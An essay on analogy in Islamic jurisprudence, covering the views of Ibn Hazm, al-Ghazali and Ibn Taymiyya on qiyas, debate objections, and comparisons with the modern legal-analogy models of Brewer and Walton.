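*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) offers a different defence of legal analogy, arguing that lawyers perceive similarity first, without a rule, and that training and experience shape what they perceive. Alexander had already dismissed as mysticism an older version, in which lawyers grasp relevant likeness directly. The newer version is more credible, since experienced people in many trades do recognise patterns that they cannot put into words. But such skill usually develops where people find out whether they were right, and a judge who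 puts a brooch with some banknotes may never learn that it belonged with the rings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports no consensus on whether arguments from precedent have any rational force.

### What the deniers still allow

Those who reject analogy can still apply a general rule to any case that falls under it. They can ban date wine by syllogism, using a well-known saying attributed to the Prophet that every intoxicant is wine and every wine is forbidden.

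Ibn Hazm reached a surprising number of rulings this way. The Quran forbids the flesh of swine, and his opponents claimed that only analogy extends the ban to the fat. He replied that God calls "it" foul in the verse, and the Arabic pronoun refers to the nearest noun, the swine, so everything that comes from the animal is unclean. The word for swine also names the whole species, so the ban covers sows. He also derived the ban on beating one's parents without extending the command not to say "fie" to them. The same passage tells believers to show their parents kindness, and beating them breaks that command directly.

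These readings are good, but they take skill. Competent readers can disagree about whether a pronoun refers to the pig or to its flesh, and a jurist who reads general words broadly enough can reach many of the rulings that others reach by analogy. So a jurist who rejects analogy may reach the familiar rulings, though the uncertainty then lies in how he interprets the text.

The results do differ where no text is worded generally enough to cover the new case. A tradition requires Muslims to wash a vessel seven times after a dog has used it, and al-Shafi'i extended the rule to pigs. Abu Hanifa and Malik, founders of two other Sunni schools, required a man who deliberately ate during the Ramadan fast to perform the expiation that a text imposes for sexual intercourse during the fast. Ibn Hazm rejected both extensions.

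Alexander takes a similar position on the common law. If the rule is to drive at fifty-five miles an hour, the rule makes a Toyota and an Acura that are both doing sixty-five alike in the only way that counts. When no earlier court has laid down a rule that covers the case, he thinks lawyers have only the same moral, factual and deductive reasoning as everyone else.

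## The view that analogy gives probable knowledge

Al-Jassas's point that the original ruling is certain and the extended one only probable doesn't explain how the jurist gets from one to the other, or why some probable conclusions deserve more trust than others. Nor does it answer Ibn Hazm, who asked how anyone could know the reason for a ruling when no text gives it. Al-Ghazali tried to answer him by describing methods for finding the operative reason, and he expected an analogy to hold up against objections from an opponent who also knew the methods.

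He took his definition of qiyas from the theologian al-Baqillani (died 1013), for whom it joins one known thing to another, to affirm or deny a ruling of both, because they have something in common. Aljalou (2020), in *Usuli Kıyasta İlleti Bulmanın Kat'i ve Zanni Metotları*, a thesis on the certain and probable ways of finding the operative reason, contrasts this with the definition of al-Maturidi (died 944), for whom qiyas makes a ruling apparent in the new case. Al-Maturidi's followers wanted to stress that God has already made the ruling and the jurist only uncovers it. Aljalou thinks the two camps differ only in words, since neither supposed that jurists legislate. For both, the jurist is trying to find a ruling that already exists, and he can be wrong about it.

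### Where probability is enough

Al-Ghazali distrusted some uses of analogy. A theologian might argue that the sky is a body, like the plants and animals that people see come into being, so it came into being too. Al-Ghazali replies that this argument works only if every body came into being, and that anyone who knows this doesn't need the comparison with plants and animals.

He thought law was different, because a jurist needs only a probable conclusion. Komath (2024), in *Defeasible Reasoning in Islamic Legal Theory*, reports his example of the obligatory alms. A Muslim who gives them has to judge from appearances whether the recipient is poor. Nobody can be certain of a stranger's finances, so if the duty required certainty, nobody could perform it.

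Komath also cites a story about the Prophet, who told his companions on an expedition to pray the afternoon prayer only when they reached the tribe of Qurayza. They were still on the road when its time began to run out. Some prayed there, because they took him to mean that they should hurry, and others followed his words literally and waited. He approved of both groups.

The story is good evidence that the Prophet tolerated honest disagreement about what an instruction meant, but weaker evidence for analogy, because neither group compared one case with another. The example of alms shows that people must often act on probable beliefs, but a critic of qiyas can agree with that and still deny that likeness makes anything probable. Al-Ghazali's case therefore depends on his methods for finding the operative reason.

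### Finding the operative reason

Sometimes a text supplies the reason, as with the Prophet's remark about cats. For other cases, Komath finds three methods in *al-Mustasfa* that jurists could use separately or together.

The first step is usually to list the features of the original case and eliminate candidates (*sabr wa taqsim*). If every feature but one drops out, the one that remains is the operative reason, provided the list is complete. In al-Ghazali's example, learning that a man is not in the Hijaz shows that he is in Iraq only if he could not be anywhere else. In law, al-Ghazali accepted a list that the jurist only thinks is complete. Aljalou accordingly classes elimination as a certain method when the list is exhaustive and a probable one when it is open.

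The jurist still needs a reason to remove a feature from the list. One test is whether the feature and the ruling appear and disappear together (*tard wa 'aks*, "co-presence and co-absence"). Grape juice is a good test case because it can be lawful, then forbidden, then lawful again.

| Feature | Fresh grape juice | Grape wine | Vinegar made from the wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes from grapes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
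| Intoxicates | No | Yes | No |
| Has the strong smell of wine | No | Yes | No |
| **Forbidden** | No | Yes | No |

The test rules out the grapes as the reason for the ban, because they are present throughout. But it cannot separate intoxication from the smell, because both come and go with the ban. If the smell were the reason, a jurist would have to permit an odourless drink that made people drunk.

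Al-Ghazali knew that the test was weak. In *The Standard of Knowledge* he denies that a feature must be the cause of a ruling just because the ruling disappears whenever the feature does. A prayer is invalid without ritual purity, but someone who is ritually pure has not thereby prayed. Purity is a condition of valid prayer, not the whole of what makes it valid. He also rejected analogies that rest only on the ruling's being present wherever the feature is. The test has a practical limit too, which Komath points out. A jurist needs several cases that differ in the right ways, and often he has one. (Anyone comparing the few technologies that governments have closely regulated has the same difficulty.)

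Al-Ghazali's remaining test is relevance (*munasaba*). A feature is relevant if basing a ruling on it would bring a benefit or prevent a harm to one of five things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. He graded these benefits as indispensable, needed or commendable, so some reasons carry more weight than others. Intoxication disables the intellect, while the smell of wine harms none of the five, so intoxication is the operative reason for banning wine, and the ban extends to date wine.

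Komath suggests that a jurist could compare cannabis or cigarettes with wine in the same way. Cannabis impairs the mind, so the analogy seems to hold. Cigarettes do not, so a jurist who wanted to forbid them would need another reason, such as the harm they do to life.

This view depends mainly on relevance, and so on the assumption that God's rulings usually serve human welfare. Al-Ghazali says that this is the prevailing custom of the law, but he could know that only from rulings whose purposes people had already understood. The unexplained rulings might not serve human welfare, so the law may look more purposeful than it is.

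The other objection is that a feature can be relevant, and so make a good reason for a ruling, without being the actual reason. When several features are relevant, the test may not distinguish between them. The Prophet prohibited trading gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates or salt for its own kind unless the two sides exchanged equal amounts on the spot. He did not explain why he chose these six. Shafi'i jurists thought that the four foods were on the list because people eat them, Malikis because they are staples that keep, and Hanafis because people sell them by measure or weight. The Hanafi rule therefore covers iron, which people sell by weight, and the Shafi'i rule does not. Careful jurists using much the same methods have disagreed about this for more than a thousand years.

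### Stronger and weaker links

Al-Ghazali did not claim that all analogies are equally good. *The Standard of Knowledge* contains a list of six grounds for extending a ruling, which begins with the strongest:

1. The lawgiver gives the reason. When someone asked about selling fresh dates for dried ones, the Prophet asked whether fresh dates shrink as they dry. He heard that they do, and forbade the sale. The same reason covers grapes and raisins.
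2. The shared feature is relevant to the ruling, as intoxication is to the ban on wine.
3. The shared feature already affects similar rulings. A Hanafi argues that an orphan girl who is a minor needs a guardian, as other minors do. Everyone agrees that being a minor matters to guardianship elsewhere, and nobody has shown that being an orphan does.
4. The two cases differ only in ways that make no difference to rulings of this kind. A tradition requires a man who frees his share of a jointly owned slave to free the whole slave if he can afford it. The tradition concerns a male slave, but sex does not affect the rules on freeing slaves, any more than height or colour does.
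5. The two cases differ in a way that probably makes no difference. If a master can free a slave by declaring half of him free, jurists ask whether he can also do it by declaring his hand free.
6. The two cases resemble each other in a way that may conceal a reason. Purification with dust requires a conscious intention, and washing before prayer is also a ritual purification, so perhaps it requires one too.

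In the example of the jointly owned slave, the jurist never finds the operative reason for the Prophet's rule. He only needs to know that the difference between a man and a woman has no bearing on it. The example is probably the best reply to those who say that a jurist must discover God's purpose before he can compare anything, though he must still know a good deal about which differences matter in that part of the law.

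Al-Ghazali admits that the grounds at the bottom of the list are weak. A resemblance may convince one jurist and not another, and they have no common standard for settling the disagreement, so he leaves the matter to each jurist's judgement. In a debate, however, he lets one side answer a bare resemblance with a bare difference. For example, purification with dust involves two parts of the body and washing involves four, which is as good a reason for treating them differently as their resemblance is for treating them alike. This partly answers Ibn Hazm's complaint that everything resembles everything. Al-Ghazali agrees that a bare resemblance settles nothing, since a bare difference cancels it out.

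Some jurists wanted stricter standards. Al-Ghazali describes one, from the "people of opinion" (a name for the Hanafis), who accepted only features whose effect on a ruling had already been proved. Al-Ghazali complains that this jurist could not defend his own school's rulings by that standard, so he called weak generalisations proven effects.

### Conditions for a valid analogy

Legal theorists also set conditions for each part of an analogy. They disagreed about details, but most accepted something like the following.

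The ruling on the original case must rest on a text or on consensus and must still be in force. Most theorists would not let it rest on another analogy. The ruling must also have a reason that people can discern, which excludes matters such as the number of units in each daily prayer, and it must not be an exception to a general rule. The Prophet once counted the testimony of a companion named Khuzayma as equal to that of two witnesses. Judges could not extend this to another man, however honest, because the ruling was an honour for Khuzayma alone, and extending it to every honest man would undermine the general rule requiring two witnesses.

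This last condition can be hard to apply. A jurist can recognise an exception when he already knows the rule it departs from, but if he has only a single ruling, he may not be able to tell whether it is an exception or an instance of a general rule.

The operative reason must be definite enough for people to tell when it is present. Travellers may shorten their prayers, and the obvious purpose is to spare them hardship. But hardship comes in degrees that nobody can measure, so jurists made travel itself the operative reason. A traveller may therefore shorten his prayers even when he is comfortable, while a porter who toils all day in his own town may not. An analogy has to follow the operative reason, even where it does not match the rule's purpose.

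The reason must also be true of the original case. Komath gives an example from al-Juwayni (died 1085), al-Ghazali's teacher, where this condition fails. Someone compares daily prayer with the Ramadan fast, reasoning that both are acts of worship involving only the body. But an old person who cannot fast may give money to the poor instead, so fasting does not involve only the body.

A reason can be true of the original case and still be useless for analogy because it applies nowhere else. Shafi'i jurists thought that the trading rules covered gold and silver because these metals served as money. As long as nothing else served as money, this reason did not extend the rules to anything else. When paper currency arrived, jurists had to ask whether the rules now covered it too.

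The new case must contain the reason in full and must have no text of its own. Al-Nazzam's example about women's hair breaks the second condition, because the law already had a ruling on slave women. The ruling must also carry over unchanged. If grape wine is forbidden, an analogy with it cannot show that date wine is merely inadvisable.

### Objections and answers

Students of Islamic law learned to attack and defend probable arguments in a discipline called dialectic (*jadal*). Al-Ghazali wrote a handbook on it, *al-Muntahal*. From this and a similar work by al-Juwayni, Komath draws nine main kinds of objection to an analogy, which have more than fifty variants. In an imaginary debate about date wine, they might go like this:

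| Objection | What the opponent argues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial (*mumana'a*) | A premise is false | Date wine does not intoxicate |
| Demand for proof (*mutalaba*) | Nobody has shown that this feature is the reason | Why intoxication and not the grapes? |
| Unsuitable basis (*fasad al-wad'*) | The proposed reason is too general | If being a drink were the reason, water would be forbidden |
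| Granting the reason (*al-qawl bi mujab al-'illa*) | The reason is right but proves something else | It forbids getting drunk, not taking a sip |
| Counterexample (*naqd*) | A third case has the feature without the ruling | Another drink intoxicates and is lawful |
| Reversal (*qalb*) | The feature supports the opposite ruling | Wine cheers people up, which is a reason to allow it |
| Lack of effect (*'adam al-ta'thir*) | The feature makes no difference to the ruling | Redness cannot matter, since white wine is forbidden |
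| Relevant difference (*farq*) | The cases differ in a way that matters | The ban is an act of devotion that concerns grapes alone |
| Counter-analogy (*mu'arada*) | Another comparison gives the opposite result | Date wine is a fermented product, like vinegar |

Al-Ghazali and al-Juwayni also supplied the defender with answers. In one of Komath's cases, a buyer has the right to return his purchase within a fixed time but dies before the time runs out. The Shafi'is say that his heirs inherit the right, as they would inherit a mortgage. The Hanafis deny the premise that it is a right of that kind, because they say it depends on the buyer's intention, which ends with his death and cannot be inherited. The Shafi'is reply that the intention is only the means of using the right.

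The most instructive of these disputes concerns a man who dies and leaves only a brother and a grandfather. Abu Hanifa held that the grandfather inherits everything, as the dead man's father would have. He pointed to three likenesses between a grandfather and a father. Either one excludes a half-brother on the mother's side from inheriting, each receives a sixth of the estate in some situations, and both are called the dead man's "origin" in inheritance law.

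Al-Shafi'i answered with counterexamples. A son's daughter also excludes a maternal half-brother, and a grandmother can also receive a sixth, but neither counts as a father. A father who murders his son inherits nothing from him, so being the "origin" isn't enough by itself. The Hanafis replied that their reason had always been the three likenesses together, and that no counterexample had all three.

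This reply is fair if the Hanafis had the combination in mind from the start, and ad hoc otherwise. A defender who may add a feature whenever a counterexample appears can rescue almost any analogy, but his "reason" will end up describing only the cases he began with. The conditions above give some protection, because each added feature should be relevant to the ruling, though it is not clear that the word "origin" is relevant.

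Al-Ghazali recognised five answers to a counterexample. The defender can:

- argue that the third case does not have the implication that the opponent claims;
- refuse to accept the third case at all;
- show that the feature is partly missing from it;
- mention an aspect of the reason that he had left out;
- say that his analogy was meant only to show that two cases go together, whatever the reason for the ruling.

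The last answer was controversial. Suppose a jurist argues that a child's property is subject to alms because the child, like an adult, is a Muslim who fully owns it. An opponent points out that some adult Muslims fully own their property but owe nothing because they have too little. The jurist replies that he only meant that children should pay on the same terms as adults, including the minimum amount of property. Al-Shirazi thought this reply abandoned the analogy. Al-Juwayni and al-Ghazali accepted the reply, and they seem to be right, since the dispute was about parity between children and adults.

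An opponent who claims a relevant difference must also justify it, because any two cases differ. Al-Ghazali required him to show from another case that this difference can affect such a ruling. For example, the law allows a murder victim's relatives to demand the killer's life, and someone might extend this to accidental killing. The extension fails because the absence of intent is a relevant difference. The victim's religion is more contentious. The Hanafis thought it did not matter if the victim was a non-Muslim living under Muslim rule, but other schools disagreed.

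Scholars disagree about what a debate of this kind proves. Hallaq describes it as a way to establish which of two opinions is true. Komath thinks this is a mistake, because only God knows the true ruling, and says the purpose was to show that rival opinions could both be legitimate. He notes al-Ghazali's warning that a debater who falls silent may simply not have thought of the answer.

Komath is right that the schools accepted each other's rulings as legitimate, but he goes too far in calling rival positions equally valid. Jurists also practised *tarjih*, weighing two probable arguments to decide which was stronger, which would be pointless if surviving a debate made the arguments equal. Two opinions may both be reasonable, and a judge may have to respect both, even though one is more likely to be true. Debate can expose a bad analogy but is much less useful for finding out how probable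 a good one is.

### Two modern models

Scott Brewer and the Canadian logician Douglas Walton have given modern accounts of how legal analogies work. Brewer asked how much "rational force" such an argument has, meaning how reliably its form leads from true premises to a true conclusion. In his model, a judge guesses at a rule from earlier cases and then tests it. The guess is an abduction, an inference to the explanation that best fits the facts. For example, if two friends have quarrelled badly and someone then sees them jogging together, the best explanation may be that they have made up.

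Komath illustrates the model with a police dog that sniffs a closed suitcase in a public place and signals that it contains drugs. A judge must decide whether this is a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits police searches. The judge first collects settled cases. Opening a suitcase to see what is in it and secretly listening to a private conversation are searches, while looking at something in plain view in a public place and overhearing a conversation in public are not.

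The judge might then propose that it is a search when officers find out something that a person has taken steps to keep private, and check that this rule fits other legal doctrines before she applies it to the dog. The case is hard because the facts fit more than one rule. The dog reveals something hidden, which suggests that the sniff is a search, but it reveals only the presence of drugs, and nobody opens the bag. The US Supreme Court concluded in 1983 that a sniff of this kind was not a search.

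Walton was more interested in how people should test an analogy once someone has made it. He treated arguments from analogy as defeasible, meaning that they give good reason to accept a conclusion until new information defeats it. In the standard example of defeasible reasoning, someone told that Tweety is a bird may reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

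In Walton's scheme for legal analogy, one case is generally similar to another, the similarity is relevant to the point at issue, and something is true of the first case. So it is true of the second, unless the person making the argument cannot answer one of four critical questions:

1. Is the claim really true of the first case?
2. Are the two cases similar in the respect cited?
3. Are there important differences between them?
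4. Is there a third case that is also similar to the first, but of which the claim is false?

These questions are easy to use, but they provide no way to tell an important difference from an unimportant one. Komath notes that Walton and two co-authors later acknowledged this.

Komath argues that al-Ghazali had already combined the two models. His methods for finding the operative reason resemble Brewer's search for a rule, and his objections resemble Walton's questions. He also went beyond Walton by working out answers to each objection.

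The comparison with Walton is convincing. An opponent who denies a premise, cites a relevant difference or produces a counterexample raises almost the same questions as Walton's critic, and al-Ghazali's test of relevance supplies a standard that Walton's scheme lacks. The comparison with Brewer is looser. Brewer's judge starts from several decisions, some on each side, and looks for the line between them. Al-Ghazali's jurist may have only one ruling and has to rely much more on its presumed purpose. The judge also has to argue about what the Fourth Amendment is for, while the jurist takes purposes from a list of five interests.

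### Komath and Opwis on al-Ghazali

Felicitas Opwis of Georgetown University offers a different reading in *Syllogistic Logic in Islamic Legal Theory* (2019), arguing that al-Ghazali recast qiyas as a syllogism to give it the certainty of deduction. The subtitle refers to his arguments for the "certainty" of legal analogy. She made a similar claim in the title of a lecture that year, that Greek logic "ascertains" Islamic law (Islamic Law Blog, 2019).

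There is considerable support for this. Al-Ghazali opened *al-Mustasfa* with an introduction to logic and took much more care than earlier jurists to put legal arguments into syllogisms. Komath objects that Opwis relies on the introduction and neglects the later chapters on legal qiyas, where al-Ghazali treats its conclusions as probable. He adds that al-Ghazali refuses there to equate legal qiyas with the philosophers' combination of two premises.

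That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because al-Ghazali's refusal concerned the meaning of the word *qiyas*, and he granted that the syllogism's conclusion follows. His books on logic are better evidence for Komath's view. Al-Hasani finds in them the principle that a syllogism yields certainty only if its premises are certain, and the remark that detailed rules about what is lawful and unlawful cannot be strictly proved. In *The Standard of Knowledge*, al-Ghazali also warns against mixing the path to certainty with the path to probability.

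The two readings are partly compatible. If every intoxicant is forbidden and date wine intoxicates, then date wine is certainly forbidden. But a jurist who starts only from the ban on grape wine, and reaches the general premise by judging that intoxication is the most likely reason for the ban, has a premise that is merely probable. Putting the argument into a syllogism makes the step to the conclusion certain, but it doesn't make the premise any more certain.

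## The view that analogy and syllogism are the same inference

Al-Ghazali classed analogy as weaker than syllogism, although recasting an analogy as a syllogism adds nothing to what the jurist knows. Ibn Taymiyya concluded that the logicians had no good reason to rank syllogism above analogy.

### The logicians' ranking

The ranking went back to Aristotle, but Ibn Taymiyya's main target was the version of Ibn Sina (Avicenna, died 1037). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Ibn Taymiyya describes Ibn Sina's logic as foundationalist, meaning that it builds all knowledge on things people know without reasoning. Otherwise, each argument would need another before it, without end. The foundation includes self-evident truths, such as that the whole is greater than the part, and what people perceive, such as that the sun is shining. It also includes reports that a great many people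 have passed on, which is how most of us know that some distant city exists.

People reach everything else by induction, analogy or syllogism. Ibn Sina held that induction and analogy give only probability, while a valid syllogism with certain premises gives certainty. The logicians called such a syllogism a demonstration (*burhan*).

They ranked analogy low because they thought nobody could be certain that the shared feature is what makes the judgement true of the original case, and without that certainty nobody can be certain of the conclusion.

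The middle term of a syllogism plays a role similar to that of the jurists' operative reason. It is the term that appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. If date wine is an intoxicant and every intoxicant is forbidden, then date wine is forbidden, and the middle term is "intoxicant". Rayan's *Ibn Taymiyya's Criticism of Aristotelian Definition* quotes Aristotle's remark that "the 'middle' here is precisely the cause". So Aristotle also saw inquiry as a search for the reason why something is so, which is very close to what the jurists meant by looking for the operative reason.

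### Lean camel meat

Ibn Taymiyya began his *Refutation of the Logicians* under house arrest in Alexandria in 1309–1310. Hallaq translated a shorter version of this work. Ibn Taymiyya accepted that the syllogism works. He wrote that anyone who knows for certain that every A is B and every B is C also knows without doubt that every A is C. But he thought that people could get the same knowledge without the syllogism, and that the theory of its many forms was not worth the effort. He compared the theory to "lean camel meat on a rugged mountain peak", hard to reach and too little to be worth carrying down.

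The logicians required exactly two premises. Ibn Taymiyya replied that the number depends on what a person already knows. Someone who knows that all intoxicants are forbidden, but not whether the drink in front of him intoxicates, needs to learn only whether it does. Other people might need three or four premises, or none. A logician could fairly answer that the man still relies on two premises, one of which he learned long ago.

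One of Ibn Sina's examples is harder to dismiss. A man who knows that mules do not give birth sees a mule with a swollen belly and wonders whether she is pregnant. He knows both premises but stays in doubt until someone gets him to put them together. Ibn Taymiyya answered that a man who has forgotten that mules are sterile does not know it at that moment, so he lacks a premise. This stretches the meaning of "know". Most people would say that the man knew it all along but had not thought of it, in which case arranging the premises helped him even though he learned no new fact.

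### From analogy to syllogism

Ibn Taymiyya's central claim was that analogy and the categorical syllogism (*qiyas al-shumul*), which is built from plain statements such as "every A is B", are equivalent. He illustrated it with date wine. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Grape wine is forbidden.
2. Grape wine is forbidden because it intoxicates.
3. So every intoxicant is forbidden.
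4. Date wine intoxicates.
5. So date wine is forbidden.

Lines 3 to 5 are a syllogism. Lines 1 and 2 are the jurist's grounds for its general premise.

| Part of the analogy | Part of the syllogism |
|---|---|
| New case: date wine | Minor term (the subject of the conclusion) |
| Operative reason: intoxication | Middle term |
| Ruling: forbidden | Major term (what the conclusion affirms of its subject) |
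| Original case: grape wine | None |

Al-Ghazali's opponent, who suggested that God might have banned grape wine as an act of devotion, was objecting to line 2. Someone who presents only the syllogism never mentions grape wine or God's reasons, but the same doubt applies to line 3. If the ban was an act of devotion that concerned grapes alone, nobody has shown that every intoxicant is forbidden. The other objections from the debating handbooks also apply to the syllogism. For example, a lawful drink that intoxicates is a counterexample to both the analogy and the general premise.

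Suppose a jurist is 80 percent sure that intoxication is the reason for the ban on grape wine, and certain that date wine intoxicates. He should then be about 80 percent sure that date wine is forbidden, or a little more, since it might be forbidden for some other reason. He reaches the same figure by syllogism if the ban on grape wine is his only evidence for the premise that all intoxicants are forbidden.

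Ibn Taymiyya concluded that whether an argument gives certainty or probability depends on what its premises are about and how well people know them, not on its form. He agreed with the logicians that the hardest part of an analogy is establishing that the shared feature brings the ruling with it, but he thought this was the same problem as finding the right middle term in a syllogism. When that link is certain, the analogy is as good as a demonstration.

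Some later logicians agreed. An Indian commentary on *Sullam al-'ulum*, a logic handbook by Muhibbullah al-Bihari (died 1707), contains the same argument. If it is certain that a judgement holds of one thing because of some cause, and that the cause is present in a second thing, the judgement certainly holds of the second thing too.

### What the conversion takes for granted

Ibn Hazm would have rejected the step from line 2 to line 3, since he refused to transfer a ruling even when its reason was certain. Ibn Taymiyya held that the ruling follows wherever its cause is present, an assumption needed to turn any analogy into a syllogism.

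The assumption commits him to the claim that Islamic law contains no real exceptions. If a single lawful drink had everything that made grape wine forbidden, the general premise would be false. Al Otaibi, in *Ibn Taymiyyah's Approach Features in Fundamental al-Qiyas "Analogy"*, quotes him as saying that the law contains no contradiction at all and that nothing in it conflicts with a sound qiyas. He defended the claim ruling by ruling. Al Otaibi mentions two earlier studies that collected rulings Ibn Taymiyya argued were consistent with qiyas after other jurists had called them contrary to it. One lists seventeen and the other twenty-five.

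The forward sale (*salam*), in which the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later, is one of these. Some jurists called it an exception because the Prophet forbade selling what one does not have. Ibn Taymiyya asked how owing goods for money already paid differed from owing money for goods already received, which everyone allowed.

This is also a reply to al-Nazzam, who argued from pairs of similar cases with different rulings. On Ibn Taymiyya's view, every such pair must contain a relevant difference, even if nobody has found it yet. But a determined jurist can always find some difference between two cases, so his claim that it is relevant is convincing only if he can show that it matters elsewhere in the law, as al-Ghazali required in debate.

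Logicians also object that the conclusion depends almost entirely on line 2. Someone who says only that grape wine is forbidden and that date wine is like it has not asserted line 2, and no valid syllogism follows from what he did say. If he adds line 2, a logician can reply that he is now arguing from a general rule rather than from likeness. Ibn Taymiyya's thesis is therefore best read as a claim about people who are willing to state their reason, and for them it seems to be right.

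This view fits two of the grounds on al-Ghazali's list less well. One is the bare resemblance between purification with dust and washing before prayer, from which a jurist might infer that both require a conscious intention. To turn this into a syllogism, he would have to claim that every ritual purification requires one, which is much more than he meant to say and would be refuted by a single purification that doesn't.

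The other example was the rule about freeing a jointly owned slave, which jurists extended from men to women without ever identifying the reason for it. They can still write a syllogism, but without that reason its general premise has to mention the original case, with something like "whoever differs from a male slave only in sex has the same ruling on this point". They can leave grape wine out of the other proof because they know why it is forbidden.

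### Flames and induction

A syllogism needs a general premise, and Ibn Taymiyya asked how anyone could come to know one. He held that only particular things exist outside the mind. There are individual people, but no "human" apart from them, and the mind forms general notions by grouping things it has encountered. So to find out whether all flames burn, someone has to observe flames.

Someone who tries to check every flame will eventually reach the one he wanted to know about and find that it burns. He then has no use for a syllogism from "all flames burn" to "this flame burns", because he had to learn the conclusion to establish the premise. If he stops early, as everyone must, he has only probable grounds for the premise, so the conclusion is only probable too. Either way, the syllogism gives him no certainty that he didn't already have. The nineteenth-century British philosopher John Stuart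 Mill made much the same complaint about the syllogism that proves a man mortal from the premise that all men are.

The argument overlooks that people can learn general truths from one another. A child whose mother tells her that flames burn can infer that the candle in front of her will burn her, without touching it. The syllogism is useful to her because her general premise comes from other people's burns. Ibn Taymiyya should have accepted this, since he counted reports among the main sources of knowledge. This does not prove the logicians right, though, because those people had to learn about flames from particular flames, and the child's knowledge is no more certain than theirs.

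He did think, according to Rayan, that Aristotle's logic was suitable for stable subjects such as mathematics, though not for the changing things of the physical world. He also accepted some general principles as certain, including that nothing comes into existence without a cause.

On this account, induction supplies the general premise of every other syllogism about the world, so a syllogism's strength depends on how many cases someone has seen. This limits the equivalence between analogy and syllogism, though Ibn Taymiyya's examples tend to hide the limit. An analogy with grape wine is exactly as strong as a syllogism whose general premise rests on grape wine alone. But "all flames burn" rests on countless burns, so a syllogism that starts from it is much stronger than an analogy with a single flame. Ordinary syllogisms often have more evidence behind them than ordinary analogies. As Ibn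 Taymiyya said, this difference comes from the evidence and not the form, but it helps explain why the logicians' ranking of syllogism above analogy seemed natural.

The strength of an analogy depends on more than the number of cases. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of pure copper can expect other samples to match, while someone who has met a hundred friendly dogs should still be careful with the next one. *Ibn Taymiyya's Criticism of the Syllogism* (Rayan 2011) describes the kind of analogy that Ibn Taymiyya proposed in place of Aristotle's logic. This analogy compares particular things and looks for the causal connection between them, using the jurists' methods of elimination and of co-presence and co-absence. Done well, it can support a conclusion from one case as strongly as many cases would. But the chemist is confident because earlier work has shown that samples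 of a pure metal do not differ in melting point, so her argument already relies on induction.

This bears on a modern attack on Ibn Taymiyya, which Al Otaibi cites. In 2017 Ibn Aqil al-Zahiri wrote in the newspaper *al-Jazirah* that it was a gross misunderstanding to treat the jurists' analogy as the origin of the logicians' syllogism. Calling it the historical origin would be absurd, because Aristotle wrote his logic about a thousand years before the first Muslim jurists, but Ibn Taymiyya was explaining how people come to know general premises. His critic is still partly right. To get from grape wine to "every intoxicant is forbidden", a jurist has to generalise, which is different from inferring directly from one case to another. The syllogism's origin, if it has one, is that generalisation, which analogy also needs if Ibn Taymiyya is right.

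### Does the original case do any work?

The table above has no entry opposite the original case, and Ibn Taymiyya accepted that the proof doesn't need one. Once a jurist has identified intoxication as the cause of the ban on grape wine, he has a general rule and can prove other cases from it without citing grape wine. But Ibn Taymiyya added that a general rule exists only with respect to some particular case, and that people come to know the rule by pointing to the original case.

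His concession matches an objection that critics raise against Scott Brewer's model, that it makes the earlier cases redundant. Brewer replies that the judge needed those cases to find and test her rule, which is close to what Ibn Taymiyya said.

Monroe Beardsley held that analogies can suggest hypotheses but not support them. A chemist might get the idea for a formula from a dream, but the dream would not be evidence for it. If the original case is like the dream, it can help someone find the rule but gives no grounds for believing it.

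One way to decide whether the analogy is redundant is to take the original case away. If the chemist discovers that she never had the dream and made the story up years later, her formula is as well supported as before. But if the New York court that treated the steamboat like an inn had discovered that innkeepers were not strictly liable for thefts, it would have lost its main reason for holding the steamboat company liable. Unlike the dream, the inn was part of the evidence for the rule, so the analogy is redundant only for someone who already knows the rule from another source.

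The original case can also be useful after someone has stated the rule. The steamboat rule covers anyone who lets a private room to a traveller for the night, so it leaves out a passenger who takes a locked cabin for a daytime crossing. A judge who has only the wording can do nothing for him, but one who remembers the inn case can ask why innkeepers were liable and whether the hour makes any difference to that reason. She might then restate the rule. Alexander would say that she is now doing moral reasoning about what the rule ought to be. He may be right, but she can still use the inn case in that reasoning.

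The charge that the original case is redundant is right when a text states the general rule, as one does for date wine. Ibn Taymiyya himself cites two versions of a saying from the collection of Muslim, a ninth-century scholar. One says that every intoxicant is wine and every wine is forbidden, and the other says that every intoxicant is forbidden. Either covers date wine directly. Most legal theorists required that the new case have no text of its own, so by that standard their favourite example of qiyas is not a proper qiyas. It is a good teaching example because everyone knows the answer, but it makes the original case look more dispensable than it is when no text states the rule.

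### An opponent three centuries old

The *Refutation* made little impression on logicians in Ibn Taymiyya's time or for centuries afterwards. One reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, is that he argued against Ibn Sina, who had been dead for about 270 years, and paid little attention to later logicians. From the twelfth century on, not all Arabic logicians believed that universals exist outside the mind, or that definitions and demonstrations are the only ways to reach new and certain knowledge by reflection. Some of them would have found Ibn Taymiyya refuting views they did not hold.

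The other reason is carelessness. Ibn Taymiyya reported the logicians as claiming that people can know a statement to be true only through a syllogism. Ibn Sina's followers never believed this, since they thought that people know the foundations without argument and reach probable beliefs by induction and analogy. He knew this, because he had set out their view near the beginning of the same book. His arguments make sense as a reply to the narrower claim that people can reach *certainty by inference* only through a syllogism, but he left his readers to work that out.

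Neither fault weakens the equivalence thesis much. The thesis is directed against the claim that an analogy can never give certainty. The logicians did make that claim, and a person could hold it without believing in universals outside the mind. Later logicians had good reasons to find the book irritating, but it contained an argument that deserved an answer.

### Certainty from revelation

The flame example implies that observation can never make anyone certain of a general statement about the world. Yet Ibn Taymiyya thought that clear texts and the consensus of Muslims let jurists be certain that every intoxicant is forbidden.

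Ibn Taymiyya, whom Hallaq called "an ardent sceptic, but a sceptic saved by religion", is less inconsistent here than he looks. Someone who says that all flames burn may be wrong about a flame he has not seen. But when a lawgiver forbids every intoxicant, his command makes it true that every intoxicant is forbidden, so nobody has to check drink by drink.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this only partly fair, because Ibn Taymiyya also thought that people could learn about God by reasoning. He rejected analogy and categorical syllogism for this purpose, since both would place God and created things on the same level. Instead he argued *a fortiori* (*qiyas al-awla*) that if creatures have a perfection that implies no defect, God is all the more worthy of it. Some creatures are living and knowing, so God must be too. His rejection of both analogy and syllogism for the same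 reason counts slightly in favour of his consistency.

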